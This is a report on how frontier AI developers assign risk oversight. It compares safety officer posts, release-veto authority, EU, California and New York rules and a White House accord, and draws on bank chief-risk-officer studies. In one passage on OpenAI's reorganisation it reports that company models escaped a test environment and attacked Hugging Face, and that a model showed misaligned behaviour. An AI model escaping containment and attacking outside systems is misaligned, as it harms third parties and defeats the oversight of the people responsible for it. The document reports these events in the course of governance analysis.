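# Chief risk officers at AI companies: authority, blocked releases and dissenting safety staff

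## What a chief risk officer does, and who does that job at AI companies

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for identifying, assessing and reporting a company's risks. Banks and insurers have had such officers for about thirty years. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly have not. They have posts with other titles, such as head of safety, Responsible Scaling Officer and chief responsible AI officer. Governments increasingly want to know who inside these companies answers for the harm a model might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. This report uses "risk officer" for all of these posts because their tasks matter more than their titles.

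A chief risk officer has four tasks. The first is to set limits on risk, or propose them for the board of directors to adopt. A bank might limit how much it can lose on a bad day's trading, and a frontier developer might decide not to release a model that gives a novice real help with making a pathogen unless certain safeguards work. The second task is to assess how close the company is to those limits, independently of the people who benefit from taking the risk, such as a trader with a bonus at stake or a product head with a launch date. The third is to report to the board, so that directors do not depend on the chief executive for all their information. The fourth is to object when the company is about to cross a limit.

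James Lam became the first person to call himself a chief risk officer in 1993, when GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, hired him to oversee its financial risks. Two years later Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million. Leeson also ran the office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could hide the losses from London. Banks concluded from this that the person who takes a risk should not also measure it.

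### Three teams and one launch

The three lines model applies that principle by dividing risk work among the people who run the business, the people who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published a standard version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model that can operate a computer unaided. The product team has the first responsibility for the risk because it is the one taking that risk. The team tests whether the model will break into other people's systems when a user asks, adds a filter to block such requests, and argues that the filter is good enough.

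The risk officer's team sets the pass mark before the tests begin. It then checks the results by repeating some of the tests with its own staff and trying to bypass the filter, and tells the company's leaders whether the remaining risk is within the limit.

Internal auditors check whether the version the risk team tested is the one customers will get, whether the risk officer signed before or after the launch, and whether anyone changed the pass mark once the scores came in. They do not examine the model or the filter. They report their findings to the board rather than to management, because an executive could suppress a finding about his or her own conduct.

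AI companies fit this scheme less neatly than banks do. A bank's risk analyst can value a trader's position without being a trader. Far fewer people know how to draw out a new AI model's worst behaviour, and many of them work in the research groups that build it. The same researchers may both design a safeguard and judge whether it works, which makes the product team and the risk team hard to tell apart.

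### Four degrees of authority

An officer can have the right place on the chart and still have no power over a release decision, the decision to make a model available outside the company. That power comes in four degrees:

- To advise: the officer tells the chief executive that a model should wait, and the chief executive launches it the next morning without having to reply.
- To delay: the officer can hold a launch for two weeks while testers repeat an evaluation, after which it goes ahead unless somebody else stops it.
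- To veto subject to override: the launch stops on the officer's word and resumes only if the chief executive decides, against the objection, to go ahead.
- To veto finally: the launch stops, and neither the chief executive nor any other manager can restart it.

Strictly, only a final veto is a veto. The biggest practical step, though, may be from the power to delay a launch to a veto that can be overridden, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If an adviser is ignored or an officer's delay runs out, the launch can go ahead. A veto lasts until someone lifts it, so a chief executive who wants the launch has to make a decision and take responsibility for it.

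### Who holds the nearest equivalent posts

Judging by public announcements and published policies, none of the six companies below gives the title "chief risk officer" to the person responsible for the risks of its AI models. The nearest equivalents as of December 2026 follow. A year in brackets marks a description or appointment that dates from before 2026 and may be out of date.

| Company | Nearest equivalent | Who | Reporting line or place in the company |
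| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan (appointed 2024), also chief science officer | Decides together with the chief executive; both inform the board |
| Google DeepMind | No single post; two internal councils | Shane Legg leads one, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King the other (2025) | Councils of senior staff inside the company |
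| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer | Natasha Crampton (2025) | Legal and corporate affairs, under the company's president, Brad Smith |
| Meta | No single public post | A leadership group approves releases (2025) | Not public |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No single public post | "Risk owners" for separate risks (2025) | Not public |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer matches the definition most closely. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before release. Its first version, in September 2023, already committed the company to appointing the officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Sam McCandlish held the post before Kaplan, and both are co-founders of Anthropic.

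Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current at the start of December. Under the policy, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports that staff have broken the policy, and interprets it where it is unclear. The officer and the chief executive can only propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

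Internal experts draft the company's periodic risk reports. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They normally tell the board and the trust afterwards. Neither this procedure nor the list of the officer's duties covers what happens if the two disagree. Taken literally, a joint decision needs both of them, so the officer could block a release by withholding consent. But the chief executive runs the company, and the policy gives the officer no express right to refuse, so on paper the officer's power could be anything from giving advice to vetoing a release.

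The role is weaker on independence. Kaplan helps lead the research whose risks he has to judge, and McCandlish, who was chief technology officer, had the same conflict. In a bank, that combination would look wrong. As a co-founder, Kaplan also has a strong interest in the company's success. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October for its stock-market listing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Kaplan has a share in that vote, so he is presumably harder to push out than a hired officer. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors, so most of the people the officer informs will owe their seats to neither the founders nor the investors.

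Microsoft's title is the closest to a bank's "chief risk officer", and Crampton works in legal and corporate affairs, outside the groups that build and sell the products. Her remit covers the responsible use of AI across the whole company, and severe risks from the most capable models are only part of it. Microsoft's February 2025 framework for those models gives executive officers or their delegates the final decision on deployment.

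Google DeepMind splits the job between two councils. Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads one that studies the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and King co-chair the other, which reviews the company's work against its principles. A council can bring in more expertise than one officer has, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn who objected to a launch, or whether anyone did.

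Meta and xAI have no publicly known chief risk officer. Meta's 2025 framework gives release decisions to a leadership group without naming its members, and xAI's divides responsibility among the owners of particular risks. Someone at each company may well do the whole job, but outsiders can't hold that person accountable for it.

### OpenAI joins safety to research

OpenAI had already divided the work among several people and groups. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can delay or block a release. Two executives, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke and head of preparedness Dylan Scandinaro, did most of a risk officer's day-to-day work. Scandinaro took up the preparedness post, which is responsible for the most severe risks, in early 2026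 after leaving Anthropic.

On July 10, 2026, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that the company had reorganised the teams under him. In a memo to staff, Chen, the chief research officer, put all the safety teams under Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend) and now became vice president of research and safety. Jain took over Heidecke's post on an interim basis and reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, by the newsletter writer aidatumpoint, who thinks this structure matters more than Heidecke's departure.

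In the memo, Chen gave the practical reasons that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that the time between releases had shrunk, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Chen added in a statement to Wired that safety work should be part of building the most advanced models and should have an "earlier and more direct role" in shaping launch decisions.

The argument for placing safety staff within research has some merit. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can add a filter or ask for a postponement, but it can no longer change how the model was trained. Staff who work alongside the researchers can notice a problem months earlier, when it is easier to fix. Qualified testers are also hard to find outside research.

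Chen, however, offered influence rather than the power to stop a launch. The case for separating safety from research applies when early influence has failed, and the safety staff think a finished model should wait while the research staff want to release it. If each function has its own head, someone above the two executives has to settle the disagreement, so the chief executive at least learns of it. With both functions under Glaese, she can settle it alone. She may settle it well, and she knows more about alignment than most executives would. But she is responsible for the progress of the research as well as its safety, she reports to the head of research, and the board may never hear about a disagreement that she settles. Banks tried to remove this weakness after Barings, though OpenAI's version is milder, since nobody suggests that anyone there hid anything.

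It is harder to say how much independence the safety organisation lost in July. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed the organisation under a research leader. Any earlier separation therefore cannot have been long-standing. The timing was still awkward, because in the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which it said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Heidecke's responsibilities had included the tests for dangerous capabilities.

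The post has also changed hands often. Lilian Weng held it until 2024, then Heidecke for about two years, then Jain on an interim basis. Other senior people left in the same summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Neither Zeff nor Axios reports that any of them left over a blocked objection. But an officer a few weeks into the job is poorly placed to refuse a launch, whatever the reason for the vacancy.

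In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone further and disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The reported disbanding came a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

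Despite the denial, both accounts describe separate people looking after separate risks. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team had a full view of the risks any longer, while OpenAI says Jain does. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) reports that the company still had a head of preparedness in July, but the spokesperson's statement does not mention one. If that post no longer exists, OpenAI's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer is two levels below the executive in charge of building the models.

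## What laws and public commitments require when a company fills the post

No rule for frontier developers plainly forbids the structure OpenAI adopted in July, which puts the head of safety two levels below the head of research. Four texts are relevant. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws about the most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on September 29, 2026.

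None of the four laws and public commitments requires every company to name a chief risk officer, and none gives such an officer power over a release. They differ in how much independence they offer and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Text | Named officer? | Independence and resources | Access to the board | Power over releases | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
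| EU Code of Practice | Only as one way to comply | On that route, no duties in research or product; "appropriate" resources | A board committee oversees the risk; no express line from the officer | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No | Left to the company | Left to the company | None, unless the company's own framework grants it | $1 million per violation |
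| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Apparently not, since its amendment | Left to the company | Left to the company | None, unless the company's own framework grants it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The Accord | No, but an internal team | The company must "empower" the team | A board committee receives reports | None | None |

### A chief risk officer, for example

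The words "Chief Risk Officer" stand in brackets, after an "e.g.", in Measure 8.1 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The measure deals with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to defining four responsibilities for that risk, and the measure sets out who might hold each:

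- Oversight means supervising how the company manages the risk. It goes to a committee of the board or to another independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risk itself. It goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring means checking how the owners are doing, which includes carrying out risk assessments. It goes to at least one member of the top executive team, such as a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".
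- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate. It goes to someone like the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with the board on top. Signatories must define the four responsibilities and divide them in a way that suits their structure, but they do not have to adopt the model in this form. A company that follows the allocation in the list is presumed to have met the measure. A company that prefers councils of senior staff, as Google DeepMind does, can still comply, but it must show the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that its arrangement meets the measure.

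The presumption's one strict condition is that the executive who monitors the risk "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that may produce it. The Code gives research and product development as examples. None of the other three texts sets as firm a requirement for independence.

On that test, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could rely on the people who most resemble risk officers. Glaese and Kaplan both have research duties. Jain's narrower job might pass, but the monitor must also belong to the top executive team, and she works well below it. Crampton, at Microsoft, meets the condition on duties more easily. Any of these companies may have given the monitoring role to a less visible executive or persuaded the AI Office that a different arrangement works as well.

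The condition covers the executive's duties but doesn't specify whom the executive reports to, so someone with no research duties could still answer to the head of research. Small and mid-sized companies need only give the monitoring task to one member of the executive team, who doesn't have to meet the condition.

Measure 8.2 requires a company's leaders to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people who hold the four responsibilities. Computing power matters because safety tests on a large model must share chips with training and customer use. But the amount of each resource only has to be "appropriate" to the risk, and the company itself is the first to judge whether it is.

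Measure 8.3 of the Code covers "healthy risk culture". Its examples include room to challenge decisions, pay and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against those who go to the authorities. These are indicators, so a company that lacks one may still comply with the measure.

In a different part of the Code, signatories commit to decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, but the commitment does not specify who decides. Before a launch, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed. The Code expressly requires this description to cover whether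 outsiders influenced the decision, but not whether the risk officer agreed.

The AI Office receives this report by the day the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those national security laws require. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. Either way, the Office reads about the decision only after the company has made it, and until then the officer has no ally with the power to delay the launch.

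### What the Commission can enforce

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns risk officers, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on this chapter to comply with the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance, however. Meta must still obey the Act, but it cannot rely on the Code's presumptions.

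Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

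The Commission can impose this large fine on a company for breaking the Act, but the Act does not require these developers to appoint anyone. According to CSET's summary, they must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. To punish a company for having a powerless risk officer, the Commission would have to argue that the company had therefore failed to assess or mitigate its risks, which would be easier after an accident.

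### California and New York enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

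California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) lists ten subjects for the framework, two of which concern the risk officer's work. A company must describe how it approaches reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively in-house, and how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out these processes. The act does not specify who should do the review, whether that person may also run research, or whether the board should hear the result.

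When a company releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the framework. The company can leave out who approved the release and who advised against it.

In California, the risk officer's best protection is the company's legal duty to follow its own framework. If the framework says that no model may be released without the risk officer's written approval, the company breaks the law when its chief executive releases one anyway. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue, may then seek a fine of up to $1 million. A company could hardly violate a framework that says only that "senior leaders consider the results of risk assessments before deployment", because that wording promises so little.

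A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. The law gives companies a small reason to be vague about their risk officer's powers, because it punishes only those that were specific. The penalty also covers only the framework that the law requires, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce powers that a company describes in a separate voluntary policy. The company still must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

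Companies can also easily withdraw specific promises. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Read literally, this rule would let it remove the officer's right of approval, launch a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The public explanation would presumably be embarrassing, which is some deterrent.

The fine itself is a weak check. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that late amendments cut the maximum for one violation from $10 million to $1 million. Only companies with annual revenues above $500 million can face the fine, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators also dropped a stronger check, a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, which was in the version of the bill described in an earlier Assembly analysis. The auditors could have verified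 whether the officer had really given the approvals that the framework described.

New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety protocol that designated "senior personnel" to be responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 replaced the protocol with a framework much like California's. They also appear to have removed the explicit duty to designate senior personnel.

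The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to name a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. State officials therefore have experience writing such a duty and may eventually want one for AI.

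### The Accord and its deadlines

The Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page, with signatures on a second. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft, the AI company whose risk officer has the most bank-like title, did not.

Each signatory agreed to four layers of control. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a company will have controls that monitor its models during training and use, and will "empower an internal team" to make sure that those controls work and any problems get fixed. It will also bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the fourth layer, an independent board committee, will oversee the teams that run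 the controls and receive reports from them and from the auditors.

The Accord doesn't mention an officer, but it provides better access to the board than the EU's Code, which does not expressly give the monitoring executive a reporting line to the directors. A safety team that reports to an independent board committee can tell directors about a problem the chief executive would rather keep quiet, though it cannot stop a launch because of that problem. The duty to make sure problems get fixed might support an argument for waiting, but a company could equally launch first and fix the problem afterwards.

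The September text had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the White House published some after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
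- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by January 31, it will try to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this White House wording from a Reuters report. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

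The order of the dates is also odd. The companies will hire auditors a month before they are required to have standards to audit against. A committee that meets on the last day of January could be reviewing standards that management adopted that morning, without an auditor's report. That is forgivable in a first round, and directors can meet again, but an early meeting alone will be poor evidence of supervision.

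The internal team's task has also changed slightly. In September, its job was to check that the company's controls and monitoring worked. In the December statement, the team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety". Under the three lines model, checking controls and monitoring is a job for people who oversee the product team, whereas the product team could monitor model safety itself. The December wording may just be an abbreviation. If it isn't, a company could meet the December deadline by renaming its existing testers.

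Nobody can fine a company for missing these dates. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The task force was firmer in October, when it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Accord gives the task force no penalty to enforce that warning.

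The signatories' commitment might gain some legal force through California's SB 53. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, Mascellino reports, and a framework under SB 53 must describe how the company approaches including "industry-consensus best practices". If the six companies agree on what an internal safety team should be able to do, each will have to address that agreement in a framework it must follow, though it could do so vaguely.

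### The cheapest appointment that meets every text

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion might already have a general counsel, or chief lawyer, on its top executive team and a board audit committee made up of independent directors. If its chief executive wanted to satisfy all four texts as cheaply as possible, the company might not need to hire anyone.

The chief executive adds "chief risk officer" to the general counsel's title and moves three compliance staff into a safety oversight team. The rest is mostly paperwork:

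- For the EU, the general counsel has no duties in research or product development and so meets the strict condition. The head of research owns the risk, the head of internal audit provides assurance, and the audit committee takes on oversight. The weak point is resources, because the AI Office could well decide that a busy lawyer and three assistants are not "appropriate" for a company of this size.
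- For California, the company adds two sentences to its framework: senior leaders consider risk assessments before deployment, and the chief risk officer coordinates internal governance.
- For New York, it adapts the same document.
- For the Accord, the three staff become the internal team. The company signs a contract with an auditor on December 30 for a report the following autumn, and the audit committee adds an item to its January agenda.

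In February, shortly before the company is due to launch a model, the oversight team learns that the researchers have not finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The general counsel cannot judge the science but can see that the testing is unfinished, and advises the chief executive to wait two weeks. The chief executive launches the model on schedule.

The company may have broken a rule, though not by ignoring its risk officer. It has to explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, which is hard to do honestly with a major test unfinished. If it tells Californians that the test was complete, it has probably made a false statement about catastrophic risk. An official investigating either matter would ask what the company knew about the model. The general counsel's email would be useful evidence, so the next chief risk officer may give such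 advice by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

In March the chief executive gives the title to someone more agreeable. The governance duties in the four texts allow this. They set no fixed term for the officer and don't require the board to consent to a removal, and only the EU's non-binding examples mention pay. Whistleblower rules might protect a general counsel who had gone to the authorities, but this one only gave advice. The audit committee may not hear of the disagreement unless the oversight team mentions it in a report or a director asks.

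A real company would probably do better than this example. Most frontier developers employ safety researchers who would not accept a lawyer with three assistants as their only representative, and OpenAI's board committee can already block releases, a power that none of the four texts requires. The example matters for companies in a hurry, or for a good company under new management.

### Should the rules be stricter?

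There is a respectable case for leaving the details to the companies. Nobody has shown which structure works best for a frontier developer, and companies' current arrangements differ a great deal. A law that kept researchers out of the post would also be hard to follow, because qualified testers outside research are scarce. The Code partly avoids this problem by allowing other arrangements, but this also means that a company doesn't have to meet its strict condition on independence if it can make a good case for doing without it.

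Flexible laws are also easier to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented the new law as a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow. Legislators wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that "targeted interventions" should weigh the technology's benefits against its risks. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, still called the restrictions "sweeping" and predicted that they would "chill" entrepreneurship, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

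Anthropic backed SB 53 on the ground that it would put in place standards the company already followed. A law that only writes down what careful companies do can still be useful, because without it those companies could legally abandon the practices and rivals might never adopt them. The EU's safety chapter went further. CSET judged in 2025 that it set a minimum "far beyond current industry practices".

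The Accord has defenders too. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as a start. Others doubt that companies will restrain themselves without a penalty. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

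The argument for flexibility is convincing on the risk officer's title and place in the organisation, but much weaker on disclosure, because any company, whatever its structure, could tell a regulator whether the person responsible for risk agreed to a release and, if not, who overruled them. None of the four texts expressly requires this, although the AI Office could ask for both facts when it reads a company's account of how it decided to proceed.

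## Whether an officer appointed to satisfy a rule reduces risk: evidence from banks

Large American banks have had to employ a chief risk officer since January 2015, and they offer the best evidence on what happens when a company fills the post because a regulator requires it. Banks whose risk officers had real standing fared better than others in the 2008 financial crisis, but banks that merely created the post seem to have become no safer, and some may have taken more risk.

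### The American rule

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the crisis. The act required large banks to set up a risk committee of directors but did not explicitly mention a chief risk officer, as Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) note in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, added a requirement to have one in the detailed rules it completed in March 2014. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had until January 2015 to comply.

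The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the officer to tell the risk committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management, and to get the weaknesses fixed promptly. The officer must also "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The bank has to pay the officer in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of its risks, which presumably rules out a bonus tied to trading profits. At banks with $100 billion or more, the rule also requires the committee to meet and review a report from the officer at least once a quarter, and to keep full records of its decisions.

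The double reporting line lets the officer bypass the chief executive. If the officer finds that a trading desk has exceeded its limit, and the chief executive wants to leave the matter until after the quarterly results, the officer can still tell the committee. The chief executive cannot complain about being bypassed, because the rule requires the officer to report to the committee.

None of the four AI texts goes this far. But the rule does not let the officer stop a trade, and it does not require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before dismissing the officer. Banking Dive reports that when James Lam, the first chief risk officer, chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he wanted it in writing that the chief executive needed the committee's approval to hire or fire the officer or change the officer's pay.

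### Three studies with different answers

Most of the research concerns the years before the rule, when banks were creating the post by choice or under looser pressure from regulators. Three studies stand out:

- The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin looked at derivatives in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay.
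- The finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of banks' whole risk function in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013).
- Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered to whom the officer reported.

| Study | Banks and years | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
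| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | The 157 largest US banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Banks with one were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Banks with stronger functions had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, 85 of them in the test of reporting lines; July 2007 to December 2008 | Officers who reported to the board or to the chief executive, against all other banks | Share returns 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive |

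The riskiest derivatives in the first study were options, swaps and credit derivatives that banks negotiated privately. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. The officers' arrival was therefore associated with more trading in certain derivatives, not in all of them.

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from facts about each bank, such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the directors responsible for risk met. Researchers usually calculate tail risk as a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. Banks that scored well on the index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. An earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli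 (2010), covered 2000 to 2008 and reached the same conclusion about risk.

The third study has the most striking results but the least data to support them. Only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported directly to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a couple of unusual banks in either group could produce much of the difference. The study also measured returns to shareholders, which can reflect luck as well as care. But the pattern also held for profits. Compared with the other banks, return on equity over the two crisis years was about 10 points higher where the officer reported to the board and 17 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

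Some of the study's lesser-known results are more relevant to what a rule can achieve. Putting the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a gain of about five points. Taken literally, these figures mean that a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to do better than no committee, while the American rule requires four meetings. I would not put much weight on the exact number, since there were few committees and the calculation assumes that every meeting had the same effect.

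### Why an officer might add to the danger

Pernell and her co-authors offer two explanations for their result. The first concerns how the officers saw their job. Risk managers gained influence in the troubled 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few bank executives wanted to hear about disasters. The managers responded by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits, and they now aimed to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit made for a given amount of risk.

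A risk officer with that aim treats unused room under a limit as waste. If the bank may lose up to $100 million on a bad day and its positions could lose only $60 million, the officer looks for another $40 million of risk that pays well. Complex derivatives were a convenient way to add it, and Pernell told the American Sociological Association that officers saw them as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits". This works as long as the bank measures its risk correctly. In 2008 banks often didn't, and the unused $40 million would have left some room for losses larger than they had estimated.

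The second explanation is what psychologists call "moral licensing": after doing something good, people tend to feel freer to do something less good. The sociologists apply the idea to whole organisations. When a bank appoints a senior person to oversee risk, the head of a trading desk may conclude that risk is now someone else's job. A trader who used to turn down a doubtful deal lets it through, expecting the risk department to object if there is a problem. But the risk department may not understand the deal, or may never see it.

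The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is the officer's aims, the bank should change how it chooses, pays and judges the officer. If the problem is licensing, even a cautious officer can do harm, so the bank has to keep the heads of its trading desks responsible for their own losses, much as the EU's Code of Practice does with research and product heads.

The pattern in the derivatives slightly supports the first explanation. Traders who had simply stopped policing themselves might have taken more risk of every kind, but the growth was in the sort of product that a return-maximising risk expert would recommend. Those products were also the most profitable of the period, though, so less careful traders might well have chosen them too.

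*Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of how chief risk officers understood their role as "business partners", found that some wanted an expert voice in important business decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. An officer of the first kind depends on still being included in those decisions, which is a reason to be helpful and will sometimes be a reason to keep quiet.

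### How all three results can be true

Pernell and her colleagues compare banks that have a chief risk officer with banks that don't, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly compare strong risk functions with weak ones. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Ellul and Yerramilli count officers so broadly, including chief credit officers with company-wide responsibility, that every bank in their sample had one by 2008.

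In a hypothetical example, three banks are the same size. The first has no risk officer, and its trading heads, who know that nobody else is watching, hold $10 billion of risky contracts. The second appoints an officer with a good title but little power, and its trading heads relax and increase their contracts to $14 billion. The third appoints an officer whom the directors listen to, and its contracts fall to $7 billion. A researcher comparing the second bank with the first would correctly conclude that appointing a risk officer can increase risk, while one comparing the third with the second would correctly conclude that a strong risk officer can reduce it.

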